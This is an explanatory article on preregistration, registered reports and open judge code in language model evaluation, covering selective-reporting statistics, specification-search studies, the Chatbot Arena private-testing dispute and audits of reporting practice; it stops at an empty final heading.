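# Preregistration in Language Model Evaluation: Adoption and Effects

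## What preregistration, registered reports and open judge code each commit an evaluator to

In preregistration, researchers post a study's questions, methods and planned analysis to a public, time-stamped record before the results exist. Registration became routine for clinical trials in the 2000s, and much of psychology followed. People who evaluate language models have begun to adopt the practice, along with two related ones. A registered report is a paper whose plan peer reviewers accept or reject before anyone runs the study. Open judge code is the published prompt, model version, and parsing and scoring rules of an automated grader.

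The main worry behind these practices is selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others because of how they came out. This can happen without anyone cheating, because evaluating a language model takes a series of small decisions, most of them with several defensible answers, and the people deciding can usually see how each answer changes the score.

### One evaluation, step by step

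Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model, A, answers questions about tax law better than an older model, B.

1. The team chooses the models, down to the version. Providers often sell several versions at once, and if the first one disappoints, the team can try its neighbour.
2. It writes a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, perhaps with a few solved examples. Small changes of wording can shift the answers a good deal, so prompts go through drafts, and the team normally reads some output between one draft and the next.
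3. It sets the sampling. A language model builds an answer by drawing one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest fragment. Length limits, retries and tools such as web search belong here too. The team can raise the length limit after watching A run out of room.
4. It picks the tasks, often from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. It may later drop some "faulty" questions, having noticed which ones A got wrong.
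5. It picks a grader. For multiple-choice questions a short program can parse the output, that is, pull the chosen letter out of the text. For free-text answers the team may use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of another model. The team can reword the judge's instructions once the grades are in, or decide late whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer.
6. It picks a metric: the share of correct answers, say, or the share of questions the model gets right at least once in five tries.
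7. It makes the comparison. B may have to work with a prompt that the team polished on A. The team also needs a statistical test, and some idea of how large a gap counts as a win.

A configuration is one full set of these choices. Methodologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices in a study. P-hacking means trying analyses or settings until one gives the wanted result, then reporting that one. HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first.

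*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists some thirty openings of this kind in experiments that treat AI agents much as psychologists treat human participants. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarking less exposed because shared test sets and standard metrics remove some of the choices. That seems right for steps 4 and 6, but the other five can stay open even on a standard benchmark. A held-out test set, whose questions are kept unseen until the final measurement, stops a team from tuning its system to them, but it protects the score only if that measurement happens once. A team that runs ten configurations on the held-out questions and reports the best loses most of the protection.

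### What picking the best result does to a number

Start with significance tests. When there is no true effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Now let the team compare A and B on twenty topics of tax law on which the two models are in truth equally good, with an independent test for each. The chance that all twenty tests stay quiet is 0.95²⁰, about 36%, so the chance of at least one "significant" difference is

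1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If researchers run twenty tests at the 0.05 level and there are no real effects, one test on average will be significant by chance. A reader who sees only that result has no reason to discount it, as they would if they saw all twenty. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) therefore argue in *The Preregistration Revolution* that a p-value is informative only to someone who knows how many tests the researchers ran. A reader who knows the number can correct for it by requiring a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each test, which brings the chance of any false positive back down to about 5%.

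Nosek and colleagues take up a point by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who wrote of a "garden of forking paths". A researcher may run only one test, but choose it after looking at the data. Different data might have led the researcher to choose a different test, and nobody can list or count all the tests that might have been chosen.

Reporting only the best of several configurations also inflates scores. If a configuration has a true accuracy of 70% and the benchmark has 500 questions, the measured score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the team tries ten equally good configurations, the best score will therefore overstate the true accuracy by an average of about 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 3.2 points. If the team reports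 A's best score of ten but measures B only once, A gains roughly three points on B from selection alone.

That figure is too high for most real cases because it assumes that the ten scores vary independently. Normally all ten configurations are tested on the same 500 questions, so an easy batch raises every score and doesn't add to the inflation from picking the highest. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to about 2.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1 point at 0.9. Real configurations also differ in quality, so it is sensible to choose the one with the best score, but that score still tends to be too high and would on average fall on fresh questions.

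Trying ten prompts is fine as long as the evaluator doesn't report the search as a test. Confirmatory research tests a prediction fixed in advance, and exploratory research looks for patterns without one. Nosek and colleagues, who prefer the words prediction and postdiction, regard both as necessary because exploration produces ideas that researchers can then test on new data. They give the example of a biomedical researcher who mixes up the two by predicting that a treatment will "improve health", measuring five health outcomes, finding that one improved, and deciding that this was the relevant one. The prediction "Model A is better at tax law" is about as vague as "improve health".

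### Where the practices came from

Medicine built the first large registries. A 1997 US law required the registration of certain trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 (National Library of Medicine, *ClinicalTrials.gov registered studies line graph*). In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors complained in *Clinical Trial Registration* that selective reporting of trials distorts the evidence, and asked for honesty about the existence of every trial, including those that make a sponsor's product look bad. *Is this clinical trial fully registered?* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) restates the rule that followed, under which member journals would consider a trial only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005. The registry entries required little information.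 In *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian (2024) credits them with letting outsiders see which trials exist and ask what became of them, but doubts that such minimal data do much against questionable analysis.

Psychologists also wanted a safeguard against the analysis problem. In *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, Chambers and Tzavella (2022) trace the idea behind registered reports to the logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that a hypothesis should be put as a question before the observations that test it. A parapsychology journal published registered reports from 1976 to 1992, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Wider adoption came when psychologists began to doubt their own literature. *Cortex* and two other journals began offering the format in 2013. Two years later, a large replication project supported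 those doubts, with 36% of the replications reporting significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 295 journals offered registered reports, and those published had reported null results far more often than ordinary articles, for reasons still debated.

### Preregistration

To preregister a study, a researcher fills in a form on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, and the site stamps it with the date. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) advocate the practice for language research and reproduce the AsPredicted questions. These cover whether any data exist yet, the hypothesis, the outcome measure, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rule for excluding observations and the sample size.

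For the tax-law evaluation, a good plan would name the versions of A and B, quote the prompts word for word, and state the sampling settings, the questions, the judge's prompt and version, how refusals are treated, and the gap that counts as a win. The team must register the plan before the models' answers are graded, even if the benchmark questions are years old. Vaccaro would also have the team disclose its pilot work, including how many prompts it tried before settling on the registered one. The team also commits to reporting all the planned analyses, whatever they show. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* counts this duty among the key features of preregistration.

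A deviation is a difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did, and it is legitimate if they report and explain it. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who registers a study of 100 infants but recruits only 60, and then finds that some fall asleep, which her plan does not cover. She can amend the plan openly and let readers judge the effect of the changes. A team whose provider retires model B halfway through the study could do the same.

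*Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* explains that basic registration documents a method without any assessment of whether it is adequate. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects that strictly following a faulty plan produces invalid statistics, whether or not the plan was time-stamped.

Later readers, especially peer reviewers, have to check a paper against its preregistration, and many do not. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* covers the published review histories of 201 articles in PLOS journals. At least one editor or reviewer mentioned the preregistration in 43% of the articles, opened it in 14%, and clearly compared it with the paper in 10%. These figures come from what reviewers wrote, so they miss anyone who opened the preregistration without mentioning it. *Use of Trial Register Information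 during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) reported a higher rate in medicine, where 34% of 676 survey respondents who had recently reviewed a trial had looked at a registry entry. Most of those who looked said they raised any mismatch in their comments, which suggests that the main problem is getting reviewers to open the record.

Hardwicke and Wagenmakers, in *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration*, distinguish two functions of preregistration. Registering a plan encourages researchers to make decisions without regard to the outcome, and it lets other people assess how much room there was for bias. A registration that nobody reads may still do some good, since only the second function needs a reader.

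Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that registration cannot prevent fraud, since a researcher can file several plans or "preregister" a study that has already run. Running a study with human participants first takes months of work, but a team could test ten language model configurations and register the best one in a day. Vaccaro's template includes a formal statement that data collection has not begun, which makes lying more embarrassing but no more difficult. Even honest plans leave some choices unspecified, and researchers will end up making those choices with the results in view.

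### Registered reports

Chambers and Tzavella describe two stages of review for a registered report, the first before the study is run. At Stage 1 the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and the reviewers can ask for changes while problems such as a badly worded judge prompt are still easy to fix. If the plan passes, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. The authors then run the study. At Stage 2 the reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reopen the question of method, and the editor may not reject the paper because the result is uninteresting. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* requires, at a minimum, that review take place before anyone has observed the outcomes and that the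 journal not withdraw its acceptance because of them.

A team that only preregisters a comparison and finds no difference between A and B may struggle to publish the result, or may never write the paper. With in-principle acceptance, the venue agrees to publish before the results are known, so the team has much less reason to hide a null result or look for a better one.

A team that has secretly run its study can also submit it as a "plan" at Stage 1, because reviewers still see only what the team shows them. The format also introduces its own selection effect. Bastian relays a concern that the psychologist Simine Vazire raised at a Royal Society workshop: when a journal rejects a plan, the authors may drop the study altogether. Readers would then have no result to find, whereas a finished study with an unwelcome result can still be posted as a preprint.

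### Open judge code

Open judge code covers only the grading step. It matters because LLM judges can be unreliable. Vaccaro points to evidence that they have systematic biases, that an answer's position can affect its grade, and that grades vary with the judge's version. Anyone with the judge code and the models' answers can repeat the grading, check the instructions for mistakes, or try another judge to see whether A still wins, but nobody is required to. Repeated grades may also differ from the originals, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

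Judge code serves as part of a preregistration if the team publishes it, with a date, before the run. If it comes out with the paper, readers see only the final version. Suppose the team wrote ten judge prompts and kept the one that put A furthest ahead. The published code runs without errors and, given the same answers, puts A ahead by about the same margin each time, but it doesn't include the nine abandoned prompts.

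Vaccaro uses this gap to separate reproducibility from credibility. A result is reproducible if someone else can run the same pipeline and get the same numbers. It is credible if there is reason to think it reflects something robust, rather than a configuration picked because it gave that result. The three-point lead in the calculation above could be reproducible and still be an artefact of picking. Outsiders could in principle expose this by trying other configurations, but Vaccaro expects few to do so, because reviewers have deadlines and running models at scale is expensive. Preregistration puts the burden of disclosure on the team, which already knows what it tried.

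When a preregistered evaluation keeps its judge code private, readers cannot check whether the judge grades tax answers correctly. If the plan fixed the judge in advance, they do have some assurance that the team did not choose it for the results it gave.

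## How much room evaluators have to choose which results to report

There is much more evidence that evaluators could choose which results to report than that they actually do so. In most studies, a team takes one question, runs it under many reasonable settings, and measures how much the answers vary. Showing that an evaluator did pick a result is harder, because an outsider has to see results that the evaluator chose not to publish.

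### How far the choice of settings can move a result

Vaccaro's case for preregistration includes a small experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull a later estimate towards it. People who have just been asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 km will guess a greater length than people who were asked about 500 km. To see whether language models do the same, Vaccaro ran every combination of the following:

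- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before the question): a human-like persona, an incentive, or nothing
- three distances for the anchor: high, medium and low
- three ways of delivering the anchor: comparative, embedded and incidental
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers: keep them or drop them

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. Each gives an anchoring index, where zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could report only three models, from three different families, that all show human-like anchoring, and readers could mistake this selection for a robustness check.

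Vaccaro calls the experiment illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The range gives the two extremes, but not how many specifications lie near them. The figure of 2,430 also somewhat overstates the researcher's freedom, because a different question or a more distant anchor is a different stimulus, and the effect may truly differ between stimuli. A paper that averaged over all five questions would have much less room to choose which result to report.

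In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test and checked the results against human labels. They looked at research in which social scientists have a language model label texts, for instance marking each sentence of a British party manifesto as economically left or right, and then run a statistical test on the labels. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 such tasks for which human labels already existed, using five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that one group of texts gets a certain label more often than another, first with the human labels and then with the labels from each configuration of model and prompt. They counted an error when the result from the model's labels differed from the result from the human labels, either on significance at the 5% level or on the direction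 of the effect.

Someone who wanted a particular wrong result could usually find a configuration that produced it. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one configuration showed a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where the labels did show one, some configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases, and some configuration reversed it in 68.3%. Because a reviewer might object to the weaker models, the team repeated the count with only the seven best. Some configuration still produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hid a difference found in the human labels in 68.1%.

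This is partly because there are so many configurations. Seven models with at least five prompts each make 35 or more, and the models give false positives about 27% of the time on average. If the errors were independent, at least one configuration would give a false positive on almost every hypothesis. The measured share is 69.7%, so the configurations must often fail on the same hypotheses.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion without trying to get a particular result. A reasonable configuration picked at random led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases for the strongest models and 50% for the smallest, compared with about 53% for random labels. When the human-labelled result was close to p = 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. Some of these errors reflect only small differences, since a p-value of 0.06 from human labels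 and 0.04 from a model's labels counts as an error.

Preregistration would do little to prevent these accidental errors. A plan fixed in advance stops a researcher from picking a favorable configuration out of a hundred, but the planned configuration can still produce errors. Even with one of the better models, it would give a false positive about one time in four. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering several configurations and reporting the results from all of them. They also found that using 100 human labels and no model labels often kept the false positive rate to around 10%.

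This study uses language models as measuring instruments rather than comparing them on a benchmark, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary evaluations. They are most relevant to LLM judges, which also turn text into labels used in a comparison. The models are from the generation of GPT-4o, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes, though the gains from size were flattening. In the Llama family, the error rate fell from 50.3% at 1 billion parameters to 36.6% at 8 billion, but only to 31.6% at 70 billion.

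### Why cheap reruns matter

Vaccaro argues that the risk of a hidden search depends on how easy it is to make another attempt and how many defensible attempts are available. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but each attempt requires recruitment, payment and ethics approval, which slows the search. Benchmark runs are cheap, but the test set and metric are fixed, so there is less to search through. Behavioural experiments with AI agents also leave many choices open, but each call takes seconds and costs cents, and there is no standard protocol to hold researchers to.

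Trying many configurations and reporting only some of them is inexpensive and also easy to hide. Ten versions of a study with human participants leave behind payment records, forms and assistants who remember the work, but ten discarded runs on a company's servers may leave no trace in the paper. It can report results from GPT-4 without mentioning that the researchers also tried Claude and Gemini. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) also note in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that rerunning the reported configuration doesn't expose the search.

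The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning, whom Vaccaro quotes, find it hard to see what preregistration would add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that cost used to limit how much researchers could search for results, and that another limit has to replace it. Vaccaro compares these experiments to meta-analyses, which cost almost nothing to redo, but which researchers now widely endorse registering because the choice of which studies to include can change the answer.

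The economists have a point, because cheap reruns let a sceptic measure the full range of results, as Vaccaro did for anchoring. But nobody outside a company can do that for its unreleased models.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a good test of the idea that standardized evaluation leaves little to select. On this public website, opened in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators, who have gone by LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena, convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). On the resulting scale, a model with a 50-point lead is expected to win about 57% of the time. The companies whose models are ranked don't write the prompts or choose the opponents or the scoring rule.

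Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could still choose from many results. A company could enter unreleased models under code names, see their scores in private, and have only the released model appear on the public leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the team collected about 5,800 battles between models from the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including the separate image leaderboard, Meta had 43. The team found none from academic labs.

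Asking a model where it comes from is an imperfect method, and some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. But LMArena did not dispute the count in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, though it disputed much else.

The same mechanism inflated the tax-law score in the previous section, but here the noise comes from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues put the noise at 347.4/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. They calculate that the best of 50 identical entries would score 17.7 points too high. Their formula is an approximation that slightly overestimates the effect, since the average maximum of 50 normal draws is 2.25 standard deviations, or about 14 points. LMArena puts the effect at around 11 points for the same 50 tests and 3,000 votes, so the two sides' estimates for identical models are not far apart. With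 only 1,000 votes, the minimum under the Arena's present rules, the noise is 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would gain about 22.

The larger figures in the dispute come from variants that really differ. In a simulation with variants scattered around a score of 1200, Singh and colleagues found that keeping the best of 20 gained about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants, which is the claim LMArena attacked. LMArena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants themselves and that the result depends on that spread. Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of Meta's variants, so they could not tell how much those variants differed.

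The two sides also disagree about whether to call the gain bias. Suppose the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an example, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3. The variance of the measured scores is then about 400 + 40 = 440. On average, 400/440, or 91%, of the winner's lead over a typical variant is real and would survive any number of new votes, while the other 9% is luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as selection bias and stress that it doesn't vanish with more votes. LMArena replies that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If the score is meant to measure how much Arena voters like the released model, LMArena has the stronger argument.

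The variant that wins may not be the best model for other purposes. A company that picks among 27 variants by their Arena scores is selecting for what Arena visitors like. It also collects some of those visitors' prompts with every variant it enters, and can train on them. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts graded by a language model, so it cannot show how people would vote.

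Singh and colleagues also tested multiple entries on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can enter twice and keep the higher score benefits from that noise. The test included only one pair of each kind. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

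Meta had many variants scored on Arena, and the public saw few of the scores, so some results certainly went unreported. The claim that Meta used these scores to choose which variant to release is an inference, because a company may also choose based on cost, speed or its own tests.

In April 2025, Meta's Arena entry for Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be a version customized to please human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

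### What the Arena changed

LMArena denied that private testing was an "unstated policy", saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules, published by LMSYS (2024), do allow companies to test models anonymously, get the results privately and withdraw. LMArena promised explicit permission to test several variants only later, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes it. Pre-release testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models.

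Later changes mainly address lucky scores and substituted models. If a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, the Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. New votes reduce the effect of early luck on the score. If the old votes still count and make up half of the total, about half of that effect remains.

A company can also have a score published shortly before a model's general release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The Arena removes the model from its leaderboard if the two differ, which addresses the Maverick problem. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

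Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on simultaneous tests, for example three per company. The newest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither measure. Companies may still test multiple unreleased variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena still shares the results only with the company.

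### What a fixed test set prevents

Judging by the Arena, a standardized test protects against selective reporting less than Vaccaro suggests, because companies can still choose which version of a model to enter and which scores to publish.

Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a fixed public test set on it, a safeguard that private testing on the Arena lacks. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of real software problems for a model to repair. OpenAI had reported a score for its o1 model, and Alejandro Cuadron got a much lower one when he ran the benchmark. Reiter explains the difference by saying that OpenAI had adjusted the test in ways that were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless. The account is second-hand, and the interpretation of OpenAI's motives is Reiter's own. Still, OpenAI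 had room to choose how to run the test even though the questions were fixed, and an outsider could find the discrepancy by running the same questions.

Fixed questions also have a drawback, which is that rerunning them does little to correct a lucky score. A configuration that happened to suit 500 fixed questions will suit them about as well every time, whereas new votes on the Arena gradually correct a score that was due to luck.

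### What companies include in their release documents

A company that announces a model chooses which benchmarks to list, and no leaderboard operator constrains that choice. Complaints about this are common. *GardenBench* (2026) claims that companies publish results on benchmarks where their models do well and don't disclose weaker results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with companies' reports, along with comparisons against competitors' outdated scores. Both rely on earlier papers for these claims, and neither measures how often selective reporting happens.

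*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tracks which of 56 benchmarks companies reported in eleven model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Most of the releases included MMLU or a harder version of it. Tests of social bias were much less common. The reports for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 each had one, the accuracy score on the BBQ benchmark, and the report for Claude Opus 4.6 had that score and one other.

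The lists also differ between companies. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmark tables from five release reports, by Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies, and kept only the benchmarks that at least two reports used. The researchers reasoned that a benchmark several developers had chosen independently was unlikely to be a one-off pick. This filter would have been unnecessary if every company reported the same tests.

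Outsiders report some of the results that companies leave out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of the pairings with agentic benchmarks (which test models on multi-step tasks with tools), 12.5% with general benchmarks and 0.8% with safety benchmarks. Most results in this collection therefore come from someone with less to gain from a high score, but few can be compared with a result from another party.

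The settings behind the scores are also poorly documented. In the collection, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one item from a minimal list of what a reader needs to reproduce them. A reader who can't see which settings produced a score can't check whether the evaluator tried others.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from the companies' own materials. The available scores clustered in mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. A score may be missing because the company ran the test and disliked the result, because it skipped a test that was expensive or on which older models had already reached the ceiling, or because the benchmark is newer than the model. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the published table without a record of what the company ran or had planned to run.

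## How often evaluations are registered, in papers and at conferences and journals

No one seems to have counted how often academic researchers preregister language model evaluations across the whole field, and the one direct count for part of it covers nine studies. Several teams have audited hundreds or thousands of papers for related practices, such as naming the exact model version. Their results suggest that preregistration is rare, since most papers don't report, even afterwards, the details that a good plan would fix beforehand.

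### The 2021 proposal

In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP). To see how common it already was, they searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main online library, for "preregister" and "preregistration". They found four papers, two that only mentioned the practice and two that shared a preregistration of their own. Van Miltenburg was the first author of one of the two that shared a preregistration.

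They gave no total for the papers they searched, but the Anthology held tens of thousands by then, so the share was close to zero. A search for two words can miss papers, such as those that spell "pre-registered" with a hyphen, but it would have to miss a great many to raise the share much.

Other reforms had been adopted much more widely than preregistration. Van Miltenburg and colleagues compared their field with a well-known 2017 list of remedies for unreliable research, and found that NLP researchers were already teaching each other statistics, posting preprints and arguing about how to improve peer review. The EMNLP conference had required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist in 2020. But hardly anyone discussed preregistration, which was also on the list. Timing may be part of the reason, because authors can complete a checklist in the week they submit but have to preregister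 before they run the evaluation.

The existing forms were also poorly suited to NLP research. The AsPredicted form has a question about how many conditions "participants" will be assigned to, which makes little sense for a comparison of two systems on a test set. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore drafted questions for NLP. The questions about experiments cover what the researchers will vary (the model architecture, say), how they will measure output quality, which parameter settings they will use, how they will split the data into training, validation and test sets, and why they chose those data. The questions about error analyses, in which researchers sort a system's wrong answers into types, cover which errors the researchers expect, how they will sample the outputs and how many judges will look at them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues hoped this would discourage the habit of showing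 a few "lemons" next to cherry-picked successes.

Reviewers of the proposal worried about extra work and about rivals who might read a plan and publish first. Van Miltenburg and colleagues answered that, in their experience, registering adds little work, and that researchers can keep a registration private until the study is finished. But private registrations make adoption harder to measure. OSF Registries, the Open Science Framework's collection, hosts more than 100,000 public registrations from all fields, according to Vaccaro. A search there would miss registrations that are still private, including those for studies that researchers quietly dropped.

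The proposal started a discussion, and in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) debated whether the field should make preregistration compulsory. By 2026 some researchers were mentioning preregistration in their titles. Examples are *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), on a method for generating code; *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), on the reliability of language models as observers; and *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). The first two cite the 2023 debate. Three papers are too few to show how common the practice is, and other authors may have registered a study and mentioned it only in the methods section.

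### One direct count

In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies that used language models to extract facts such as tumour size and grade from breast cancer pathology reports. They screened 847 records and kept nine studies, two of which had registered protocols.

Two of the nine evaluations (22%) were registered, but nine is too few to draw much of a conclusion about others. Even if they were a random sample of medical evaluations, the true share could lie between roughly 6% and 55%. The sample isn't random, since all nine deal with one kind of document in one disease. A registered protocol may also be much vaguer than the plan described earlier for the tax-law evaluation.

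### Protocols and locked test sets

In June 2026, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues published a much larger audit, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, which scored how well papers describe their protocols. Systematic reviews gather and assess all the studies on a question, which involves tedious work such as screening thousands of abstracts and copying numbers out of the papers that pass. Lai and colleagues searched nine databases up to 1 December 2025 and found 229 studies that tested whether language models could do this work, containing 440 separate tasks.

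Each reporting item received a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more complete information. The average was 0.52 across all items, 0.30 for model details, and 0.12 for information about the protocol.

The 0.12 is an average score for reporting, not the share of studies that were preregistered. Since no study can score below zero, at most about 12% can have received full marks for protocol information, and fewer if some earned partial credit. A study could have a registered plan and fail to mention it, but researchers who register a plan have good reason to report it.

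Lai and colleagues also checked whether the researchers had locked the test set before tuning the prompt, so that it was truly held out. The papers did not report doing this for 439 of the 440 tasks (99.8%).

Some teams may have kept their test data separate without reporting it, so the true failure rate may be lower than 99.8%, but readers can't tell which teams did. The authors still drew the kind of conclusions that confirmatory tests are meant to support. For 64.8% of the tasks, they claimed that the model outperformed a comparator, and for 47.5%, that it was ready for practical use, though they nearly always qualified the second claim.

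Unfamiliarity with registration is a poor explanation for unregistered evaluations, at least among people who write systematic reviews. *Open Science Practices in Systematic Reviews From 2014 to 2024* found that 210 of 300 reviews from 2024 (70%) reported a registered or available protocol, up from 42% in 2020 and 35% in 2014. People who test language models on review tasks work on the same kind of problem as these reviewers, but the comparison is imperfect because reviewers have their own registry, PROSPERO, and many of the people testing models may come from computing.

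### What other audits counted instead

Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 articles that tested how well chatbots answer medical questions. They recorded dozens of features of each article, but not whether its authors had registered a plan. The features they recorded show how much the investigators could decide as they went along. In 89 of the articles (65%), the investigators judged the chatbot's answers by their own opinion, with no outside reference such as a clinical guideline. Only 16 articles described any blinding, and only 16 explained why the investigators had picked their models. Only one mentioned a stage of trying out prompts.

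Huo and colleagues searched for these articles in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the articles are old by the field's standards. Many of the investigators were clinicians with no background in machine learning. Later radiology papers look somewhat better on some points but not on others. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies published by the end of 2024. Of the 82 that compared three or more readers, human or machine, only 15 adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons.

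Suh and colleagues also compared papers from before and after July 2024, when a reporting checklist called TRIPOD-LLM came out. The share of papers giving their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, and no other item changed significantly after correction for multiple testing. This is weak evidence about the checklist's effect, because authors had probably finished most of the later papers before they could have read it, but it does count against the idea that reporting was already improving without it. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* likewise found that few of 23 studies reported sharing code or taking other steps to make their work reproducible.

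*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is by far the largest audit and goes beyond medicine. It collected 112,303 records that matched search terms for language models and kept 18,574 papers that evaluated a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. It mainly studies how far the tested models lag behind the best ones available, but it also checks whether papers report their evaluation settings. Of the about 4,760 papers whose full text it could obtain and process, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Some models can spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this mode on or off. Of 524 full-text papers on such models, 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on.

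Gringras and Salahshoor also summarise an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, who covered 159 medical papers in leading journals. The four audits can be set side by side on the details that they share:

| Audit | Papers | Model version | Full prompts | Date of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | 137 on chatbot health advice | 0.7% | 67.9% | 39.4% |
| Suh and colleagues | 246 in radiology | 27.6% | 41.1% | 35.8% |
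| Ko and colleagues | 159 in leading medical journals | 96.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | about 4,760 full texts in five fields | not compared | not compared | 18.4% |

The share of papers reporting the model version ranges from under 1% to 97% across audits, probably more because the auditors applied different standards than because the papers differed. Huo and colleagues found only one article that described the version fully, although 59 said whether they had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Dates are easier to compare. About half of the papers in the leading journals gave one, compared with fewer than a fifth in the much broader collection.

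The time stamp on a preregistered plan is useful only if readers can see that the runs came later, but more than 80% of the papers in the largest audit don't say when their runs took place.

### Why the count is missing

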